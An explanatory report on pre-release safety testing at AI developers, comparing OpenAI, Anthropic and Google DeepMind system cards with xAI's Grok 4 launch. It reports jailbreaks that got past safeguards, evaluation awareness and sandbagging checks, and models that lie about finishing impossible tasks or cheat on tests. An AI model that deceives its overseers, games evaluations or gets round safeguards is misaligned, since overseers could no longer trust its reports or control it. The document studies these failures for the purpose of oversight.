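# In-house safety testing at Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese AI developers

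## What testing capacity consists of and how outsiders can see it

Companies that build the most capable AI models commonly test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They also publish some of the results. The first companies published policies on this testing in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that also tests models. Parts of that promise have since become law in some American states and in the European Union.

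Developers' own staff still do most of the testing. An outside organisation can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets it in, so what the public knows about a model on the day of its release depends on how much the developer was able to test and how much of that it chose to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most. Seven other developers of powerful models have published less, and some almost nothing. They are Meta, which owns Facebook; xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok models; the French company Mistral; and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. How much better they could do with the people they have depends on their testing capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, tools, time and authority a developer has for testing its own models.

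### One model, from its last training run to its release

A developer that follows the practice of the large American companies already has a safety framework by the time it finishes training a new model. This is a published policy on which risks the developer tests for, which results it considers too dangerous, and what it does when it finds them. The framework is based on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. METR quotes an OpenAI threshold that a model crosses when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

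Testers cannot measure that quantity directly, so they estimate it through dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno separates these from alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. An obedient model can still be dangerous if its user is. Musheno also warns against inferring danger directly from a high score, since a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges needed to do it. The danger depends on how much closer the model brings a particular person to a particular harm, given what that person already has. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call this margin over conventional tools "harmful capability uplift" and argue that developers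 should measure it on human users.

Our developer's testers want at least two versions of the model. The version customers will get has refusal training, so it declines requests such as help with a pathogen, and a low score may show only that it declined. A helpful-only model has no refusal training, so the testers can see what it is able to do. They then try to draw out the most it can do, a process called elicitation, by giving it tools such as a command line, letting it try many times, improving the prompts or training it further on the task. When elicitation is done badly, it mostly makes the model look safer than it is. Even skilled testers may fall short. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a hostile state, since evaluators may be unable to match its resources and specialists.

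Models' own behaviour can also make test results unreliable. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn when someone is evaluating them. Because of this evaluation awareness, a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

If the imagined model crosses the biological threshold, the developer needs safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse of a deployed model, such as refusal training, filters on user input and account monitoring. The next step is red-teaming, in which people or automated tools deliberately attack the model to find harmful behaviour or ways around the safeguards. If they succeed, engineers have to fix the problems and someone has to decide whether to delay the launch. These steps assume that the developer keeps the model on its own servers. If the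 model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards on copies. Users can train away the refusals, so the helpful-only result roughly describes the model the public will have.

On launch day the developer publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what it found. Some developers call it a model card or a preparedness report. A useful card gives the version tested, the tools the testers supplied, the scores of human experts for comparison, and the decision under the framework. The version matters because training sometimes continues after the tests. Google DeepMind acknowledged making very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the version it tested and the one it released. It did so in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts graded nine developers.

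### What the work takes

The steps above vary enormously in price. For a question set, the main expense is building it. METR (2026), in an essay on a laboratory trial it helped run, puts the cost of building two leading biology sets at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A developer with access to the questions can then test each new model for little more than the price of the computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-hosting company's site, describes work that cut the computing for one large collection of fixed tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking of models nearly unchanged, though ranking models is easier than determining how close one is to a threshold.

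Tests in which the model acts as an agent, working through many steps with tools, are harder to make cheaper in these ways. Running nine models once through nine agent benchmarks costs about $40,000, according to the same article. Single runs are also unreliable. On one benchmark, an agent succeeded 60% of the time on one attempt but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole set eight times would cost roughly $320,000. University groups cannot easily pay that, but it is a small sum for a company that spends $50 million or more on training a model. Cost alone is therefore a weak explanation when a large developer reports no agent tests.

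Expert red teams are harder to obtain than question sets. They need biologists who can tell a workable protocol from one that only looks plausible, or security researchers who know what a real intrusion involves, and these experts must repeat their work for each new model. Anthropic used nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to test a single model, Claude Opus 4.7. Materials for testing cyber offence can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must exploit serious software flaws that nobody has yet made public. Information about one such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have been bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

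The extreme case is a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 people with little or no laboratory experience who were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the then-current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Among participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When all the tasks were pooled, AI raised the chance of success by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a range from a slight hindrance to a 2.6-fold gain. OpenAI's o3, one of the models used, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting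 questions in their own specialties. Even allowing for the uncertainty in the trial, the gap between that score and the laboratory results is too wide for question scores to stand in for laboratory work.

That trial cost $1.9 million, less than the more expensive of the two question sets. METR therefore names a shortage of talent as the main obstacle, especially of people who can organise such a study. The trial took a team of four people more than a year. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly concludes that these studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

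METR says developers usually have days or a few weeks, rather than months, between the end of training and release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human trial on its current flagship model. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, on several models at once, and using the results to check the question sets that developers rely on between trials. It concedes that this works only where a release is reversible, so that a developer can tighten safeguards after a worrying trial result. Developers of open-weight models cannot do that, so they have to rely more on testing before release.

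Testing capacity also includes the authority to act on results. A tester who finds something alarming in the last week before a launch needs somebody with the power to hold it, and outsiders see this part of testing capacity least. In early August 2026 OpenAI slowed a model whose cyber capabilities had reached what it called a critical threshold, but it has not disclosed who made the decision. Days earlier, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, whose job was to judge such risks. OpenAI denies having disbanded it. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the biological and cyber work, so the dispute is partly over what to call the arrangement, and it is unclear from either account who can stop a release.

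### Moderators and testers

A head count of safety staff can overstate a developer's testing capacity if it combines content moderators with dangerous-capability testers. Moderators decide whether posts, images or chatbot replies break a rule, and they do this for as long as the product is in use. Dangerous-capability testers try to establish, preferably before launch, what a determined attacker could do with the model if it didn't refuse. Neither job prepares someone for the other. A social media company may employ many moderators but no virologists, and a model that reliably refuses to insult people may still be able to break into a power company's network. Counting the two groups together would make a developer with a large consumer platform, or one under strict speech rules, look well prepared for risks it may never have examined.

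The engineers who build safeguards fall between the two, and published numbers tend to group them with the testers. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams, and to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Of the five companies that answered, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's work as jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and similar product safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, has put the number of people working on safety at the company at about 200 (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). That total includes people who build guardrails, train models towards human values, write the rules for model behaviour and investigate misuse, as well as those who run evaluations. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts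 Don't*, roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That may be the right order of magnitude, but it doesn't count testers separately either.

### Not tested, not published, published

If a system card doesn't mention a given danger, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer never tested for it or tested for it and withheld the result. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem in its own grading, where poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

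A system card is the best evidence that a test took place, but it is a weak guide to everything else because the developer chooses what to include. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers made little effort to draw out its capabilities, and readers can't tell which unless the developer describes its methods. Surveys cover some of what system cards omit. Z.ai told the Institute that the version of GLM-5 it released was the one that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but it published no details of any such evaluation. This suggests that Z.ai tested the model without publishing the results, though the evidence is a tick-box answer that nobody verified. Occasionally, a developer also says outright in a survey that it did not run a test. OpenAI said it had not trained GPT-5.5 further on dangerous tasks to see how much more dangerous it could become,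 because it does not release that model's weights. When a company doesn't respond to the survey, as xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't in 2026, readers can't infer anything about its testing.

Outsiders can get a hint of what a developer lacks or intends from its job advertisements. An opening for a biosecurity specialist may mean that the team is growing or that an existing post is vacant, and the advertisement doesn't show whether anyone was hired.

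Former employees can report things that no document records, such as a test that managers cut short or a warning they overruled. They know only about the work they were close to, up to the day they left, and many leave to campaign for a cause. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and then argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants. That argument deserves consideration, but it is different from testimony about a particular test. Current employees have reasons to keep quiet. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, they warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, a charge the company answered in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. A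 lack of complaints from a developer's staff is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

The last source of evidence is testing by external evaluators, organisations outside the developer such as Apollo Research, SecureBio or a government institute. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, argues that independent tests let others verify a company's claims and complement its internal work. These tests are the strongest evidence about the model but reveal less about the developer, because an outsider who finds a dangerous ability does not learn whether the company missed it or knew and kept quiet. They are also limited by the access developers give. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model where they once had weeks, through a single connection that they share with other testers and that caps their use. Developers may also give less access than they promise. OpenAI's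 chief executive spoke of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone with the hardware can test them without asking the developer, though only after release.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three leading labs, are the natural comparison because they disclose the most about their testing. All three document evaluations tied to a safety framework, test helpful-only versions of their models and bring in external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers placed them in a separate top tier for risk assessment but gave none of them higher than a C+, so a developer that matched them would still have work to do.

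## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test before a release

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published results from fifteen dangerous-capability evaluations of its own and findings from five external evaluators. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the work test by test, so it is a useful standard for judging developers that publish less.

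OpenAI's safety framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and what the company calls AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research. The relevant thresholds are High and Critical. OpenAI already treated the previous model, GPT-5.4, as High in biology and cyber, and it treated GPT-5.5 the same way. It still had to determine whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical in either area, or High in AI research.

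### Biology tests

OpenAI concentrates on biology rather than chemistry because a biological attack could do more harm. Four of its seven biology tests cover practical laboratory knowledge, especially working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied 350 virology questions of this kind, and all the models in OpenAI's comparison beat the median expert's score of 22.1%. OpenAI made a second set by removing the answer options from 108 multiple-choice questions about published lab procedures, so that the model has to explain the fix itself. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took the same test, and GPT-5.5 scored below their consensus score of 54%.

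For the third set, OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions that people can rarely answer unless they have done the work or know someone who has. The experts' consensus score was 80%. GPT-5.5 scored lower, while GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model using more computing per answer, scored 81.67%. Models declined some questions, so OpenAI also calculated the highest score each could have reached by counting every refusal as a correct answer. The fourth set asks three questions about each of 52 procedures that scientists wrote up from their own laboratory work. The procedures are not online, so the model can't simply have memorised them. OpenAI compares the model's score with that of an expert at the 80th percentile in a group of twelve, which was 36.4%.

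The human baseline differs between tests, which affects how alarming a result looks. A median expert's score is much easier to beat than a consensus of experts. GPT-5.5 can therefore score above "expert level" on one test set and below it on another without being any better at the first subject.

The other three tests cover biochemistry and the design of biological molecules, and OpenAI set a warning level for each. For general biochemistry, the warning level was a score 30 points above GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, which was 1.35 points above GPT-5.4. If OpenAI always compares a model with its immediate predecessor, scores could rise substantially over several releases without reaching the warning level.

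In the protein test, the model must identify which of five candidate proteins binds to a given target, but it is not told that only one does. OpenAI's warning level is 50%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, even with four attempts at each problem. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so a score this close to zero may partly reflect the model's approach, such as naming several binders. The last test compares the model with a free program at designing DNA sequences that bind to proteins controlling gene activity. GPT-5.5 beat the program 13.82% of the time, far below the warning level of 80%.

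### Cyber and AI research tests

Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or website to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a Linux machine with common hacking tools and used only challenges that its in-house cybersecurity expert had rated professional level. The model did so well that the test can no longer measure improvement, and OpenAI didn't run it on GPT-5.5 Pro.

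OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, to measure how consistently the model could find and exploit them without seeing the applications' source code or descriptions of the flaws. It counted success on single attempts because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to notice. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble getting the others to work on its own systems.

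A third test uses 15 emulated computer networks. In one, the model has to exploit a web application, steal valid login details and change access rules so that it can move on to other machines. The scoring is generous, since a model passes a network if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 networks and GPT-5.4 passed 11. The one GPT-5.5 failed required it to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic.

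The most open-ended test comes closest to OpenAI's definition of Critical, which a model meets if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended real systems, without human help. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 work for days on web browsers and other widely used software. The model reproduced crashes, analysed their causes and found credible memory errors, some of which gave it partial control over the program. It never turned one into a complete attack, which OpenAI attributes mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work.

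OpenAI took the result as evidence that the model was High but not Critical. The second conclusion is weaker. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and that longer runs, further training or better tools could reveal more.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's ability to do AI research in four ways. In one, the model had to diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and its median score was 50.5%. Another used 20 harder problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the models compared, with 5.8%. The other two tests used programming tasks from the company's internal code and 30 public machine-learning competitions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of matching a good mid-career research engineer,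 which is the company's High threshold.

These results come from the company's own research, which makes them relevant to what it most needs to know but also means outsiders can't repeat three of the four tests. The passage explaining why the results rule out High names GPT-5.4, apparently because someone copied it from the previous card, which suggests the write-up was rushed.

### What the external evaluators could see

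OpenAI gives access dates for only one of its five external evaluators, SecureBio, which had access from 2 to 9 April. The model launched two weeks later. SecureBio tested two unfinished versions with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, though the model could still refuse requests. In one agent test, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. On knowledge questions, the later version beat every human expert score. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. It planned to repeat its evaluations on the released model.

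Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI, got deeper access. Each received a version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. CAISI examined whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in this ability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

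UK AISI's cyber tests produced weaker results than OpenAI's 14 networks out of 15. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. It failed on a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI still thought the first result might mean that the model could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself once it had access to the network. Performance was still rising when attempts reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

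The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.5 on eleven long attack scenarios. The model solved seven at least once, compared with five for GPT-5.4, and its average success rate was 26%, up from GPT-5.4's 9%. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.5 significantly helps novice and moderately skilled attackers, though it saw weaknesses in areas such as staying hidden.

UK AISI also attacked the safeguards. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards. It reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, but UK AISI couldn't confirm that its own method no longer worked because OpenAI had given it a wrongly configured version to test.

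Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deception and sabotage. When given an impossible programming task, the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Another test rewarded scores below 50% to see whether the model would underperform on purpose. It scored 99.6%, but this is not reassuring, because it showed clear signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples and may have done its best because it recognised a check for deliberate underperformance.

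### Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a week before GPT-5.5. Its card is 232 pages long, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. That is more than five times the length of OpenAI's, although a good part of it covers ordinary benchmarks and the model's welfare. The card describes outside tests of cyber capability, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has no manipulation test. Anthropic also trained a helpful-only version, but unless it notes otherwise, its results come from the final version with safeguards. Testing the final version avoids the mismatch that SecureBio faced, but refusals may lower the scores.

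Anthropic relied partly on its assessment of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested earlier that month and decided not to make generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. According to 4o4 AI's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarises a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged that Mythos raised no unacceptable concern under its safety framework, so the weaker Opus 4.7 didn't either. This approach saves a lot of testing, but only a limited group of partners could use Mythos, while anyone could use Opus 4.7. A risk that is tolerable with a few vetted users may not be tolerable with millions. Mowshowitz also criticised Anthropic for leaving cyber risks off the framework's formal list, even after Mythos had shown how capable a model could be in that area.

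Google DeepMind published much less about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it released in February 2026. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nine pages long, with one table of dangerous-capability results and no mention of outside testers. The company calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert below each one as a safety margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert for cyber but none of the critical levels.

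The Google DeepMind model averaged 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, where 1 is the level of a human reference solution. On one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94. Google DeepMind still placed the model below its alert threshold for AI research. The company didn't publish the threshold score, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

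Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the methods behind these results. It includes a manipulation study with 610 people, and OpenAI's card has no study of this kind. Some participants discussed a topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and the rest read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared participants' opinions before and after, and measured whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a change in belief were up to 3.6 times as high with the model as without AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

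Gemini 3 Pro's cyber results depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google DeepMind's older set, but none of the 13 in a new set that simulates complete attacks. Outside groups, which the company doesn't name, used their own methods to test a similar but earlier version of the model. They found a substantial tendency towards deception in certain limited situations.

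Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off Google DeepMind's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it did better on some of the biology questions. In the meantime, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm rather than on capability alone. The change is defensible, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a wide gap between question scores and practical results. But a reader who sees only that Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the alert could easily conclude that it was less capable.

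### The cards of autumn 2026

OpenAI ruled out Critical cyber capability for GPT-5.5 in April. By September, its GPT-6 Astra had crossed that threshold, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The public version won't build demonstration exploits, and OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning more closely in internal use. The company has also put more computing into its tests. Automated searches for universal jailbreaks took over 700,000 GPU hours for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, which was released between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

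OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is much larger than an external evaluator could usually gather, and it resembles real work more closely than invented scenarios do. But OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish. It also reports that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

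In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cyber evaluations. METR tested the company's claim that the risk from automated AI research remained low, and its findings were consistent with the claim. Anthropic also still relies on earlier assessments. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the company points out that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed.

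The biggest change in reporting is at Google DeepMind. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate sections on elicitation, independent external testing, and whether the model recognises tests and underperforms on purpose. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone is longer than the entire Gemini 3.1 Pro card from February, so that card is a poor guide to how much the company can report when it chooses to.

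### Who runs the tests and who decides

When GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI's Preparedness team built and ran dangerous-capability evaluations as part of a wider safety organisation called Safety Systems. This was before the summer's disputed reorganisation. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team investigates what its models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, while its Safeguards team builds and operates protections against misuse. Google DeepMind has specialist red-teamers who it says work outside the team that develops the model. Its cybersecurity team also compares outsiders' findings with its own.

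None of the three publishes how many people do this testing. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, they named teams but didn't give their sizes, and Zico Kolter's figure of about 200 people at OpenAI covers all safety work.

The cards show that a lab's capacity for testing depends on more than staff numbers. OpenAI brought in 19 scientists to establish the human score for one biology test and 12 for another, and Google DeepMind had a third party help build its cyber challenges. A small team with a budget and good contacts can get a lot of expert work done without having the experts on staff.

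It is harder to tell who has the authority to stop a release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal version of the cyber safeguards report and found that the protections sufficiently reduced the risk. The Future of Life Institute objects that the company's leaders can override this group. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, but the Institute found it unclear whether any body at the company can halt a launch independently of its executives.

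### Late and missing reports

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), it had still not appeared a week later, although Google had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about its risk assessments. Google later published a card, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome".

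British lawmakers later wrote to the company about what they called "a troubling breach of trust", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They complained that the card lacked detail about external evaluations and that Google wouldn't confirm whether UK AISI had taken part. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments. If its account is right, the company did the testing but published the results late, and for several weeks the only public evidence of the testing was a spokesperson's statement.

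Something similar happened in February 2026, when Google launched an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think without safety results. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026), the company eventually explained that it didn't think the improvement triggered the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share them soon.

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Skipping the report may be a sensible way to save effort on a weak model, but this approach lets the developer decide which releases need one. Three months later, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card.

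Even when a developer publishes a detailed card promptly, it is still assessing its own work. External evaluators mostly run separate tests, and no independent body reviews the internal evaluations at any of the three labs, for example by checking the raw results or whether the testers tried hard enough. The Future of Life Institute also complains that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

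Testing before public release can also come too late for risks inside the company. External testing at OpenAI finished after staff were already using the model widely. One of OpenAI's own alignment tests for GPT-5.5 used records of employees coding with a pre-final version. If a model tends to sabotage code or ignore restrictions, its developer's own systems are among the first places it could do damage. The Institute recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use begins.

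## xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card, July 2025

Late on 9 July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 to paying subscribers and to companies that build software on its models. xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), called the model "the most intelligent model in the world". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes a livestream in which Elon Musk and several researchers had it solve an advanced maths problem, draw two colliding black holes and estimate who would win baseball's World Series. Independent testing gave some support to xAI's claim to lead. Willison's *Grok 4* (2025) reported the day after the release that the testing company Artificial Analysis had given the model a score of 73 on its index of general ability, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

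Willison also noticed that the model had no system card. That matters more for a leading model than for a weak one, because the developer of a leading model can't point to a stronger one that has already been tested. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI never joined the 2023 White House commitments, under which several companies agreed to publish reports on their major releases. But at the 2024 Seoul summit, xAI did promise to disclose what its models could do and to be transparent about its risk assessments.

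### The critics and the reply

Shortly before the launch of Grok 4, an earlier version had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI had apologised. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor but found xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had published no information about safety or dangerous-capability evaluations, and that he couldn't tell whether the model had received any safety training. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had published some reports late, but argued that they at least assessed their models before release and documented the findings. Al-Sibai quotes both researchers at length in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible"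 Grok Scandal*.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" that the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. He didn't give the results. xAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed or would be released.

xAI had published no safety documentation for Grok 4, and Hendrycks didn't dispute that. He disputed the stronger charge that it had run no tests, which critics could only have inferred from the company's silence. As an adviser, he was better placed to know than employees of rival companies, and a flat denial would have been embarrassing if a leak had contradicted it, so his reply is decent evidence that xAI had run some tests by mid-July. Neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai reports him saying that the tests were finished before the launch.

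The reply didn't reassure Marks, who wondered which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. "Dangerous-capability evals" could mean an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or weeks of work by agents and specialists. A low score could reflect poor elicitation, and a high one would be reassuring only if xAI had acted on it. Al-Sibai concludes that whether xAI tested hardly matters without a published card. That goes a little too far, since private tests can still protect the public when a developer acts on them, but nobody outside xAI could check whether it had done so.

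After the launch, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects. xAI said the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, so it looked up what its maker thought. The company changed the model's instructions and published the changes. xAI had either not tested for this behaviour, missed it in testing, or found it and released the model anyway.

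### An anonymous test of the safeguards

On 10 and 11 July, an anonymous user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked Grok 4 for help with several kinds of serious harm. The user's post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), describes requests made with little or no attempt at disguise. The model often identified a request as dangerous in its reasoning and then answered it anyway. By 15 July xAI had added simple filters that blocked some queries, but the user reported that they stopped none of the methods in the post. The user also spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff and saw no further changes.

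The post is weak evidence about how often the safeguards failed. It gives no count of attempts and no results from other models on the same requests, and the user had no interest in checking whether the answers would work. The user also didn't test malicious code or advanced biological weapons. Still, one person got these answers in two days without special skill, and Barak independently made a similar complaint. The post doesn't contradict Hendrycks, because xAI could have run every dangerous-capability evaluation he had in mind and still released a model that refused very little.

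A commenter under the post objected that refusals mostly serve to protect a brand, and that the danger of a catastrophe depends on how capable a model is. The objection has some merit, particularly for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. It is less persuasive for weapons, where a refusal can deny the person asking a capable model's help. xAI also turned out not to share the commenter's view.

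### What xAI reported in August

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It runs to about seven pages before the references and covers three subjects: whether people can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as lying, and whether it has knowledge or skills that could help an attacker.

To test for abuse, xAI wrote thousands of requests that showed a clear intent to commit serious crimes, translated them into several languages and had another model judge the replies. Grok 4 answered 0% of them, to the nearest percentage point, and at most 1% when xAI added jailbreaks. It did worse on AgentHarm, a public test in which a model can use tools to carry out harmful tasks, and complied with 14% of the requests. AgentHarm can also be run with jailbreaks, but xAI published only the result without them. AgentDojo, another public test, measures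 how often attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it works with. They succeeded 2% of the time.

xAI measured lying with MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions. Each asks a model about something under pressure to lie and then again neutrally, to see whether it contradicts what it believes. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. A test from Anthropic found that a user's wrong guess lowered the model's accuracy by 7% on average. xAI also built a test of political bias, which compares the tone of answers to mirror-image questions about opposing groups. The average was 0.36, on a scale where 0.5 means some bias and 1 means significant bias.

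The most worrying results were in biology. xAI removed its safeguards for these tests and ran them on two versions of the model, the API version and the website version. On SecureBio's virology test, they scored 60% and 71% respectively, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI used only the questions without images, so the comparison may not be quite fair to the experts. On BioLP-bench, where the model has to find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure, the scores were 47% and 44%, compared with 38.4% for experts. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, the API version scored 87% in biology, 83% in chemistry and 79% in cybersecurity.

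The same version solved 43% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag problems, without hints. In a persuasion game from OpenAI, it got a weaker xAI model to say a secret word 12% of the time.

Only the refusal and political bias tests were xAI's own. Every dangerous-capability evaluation in the card was developed elsewhere, and Hendrycks co-authored the virology test, MASK and AgentHarm. Using outside tests is acceptable and makes results easier to compare, but running existing question sets takes little effort, so the card is evidence of only a modest testing effort. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also borrow tests, but they have added harder ones of their own.

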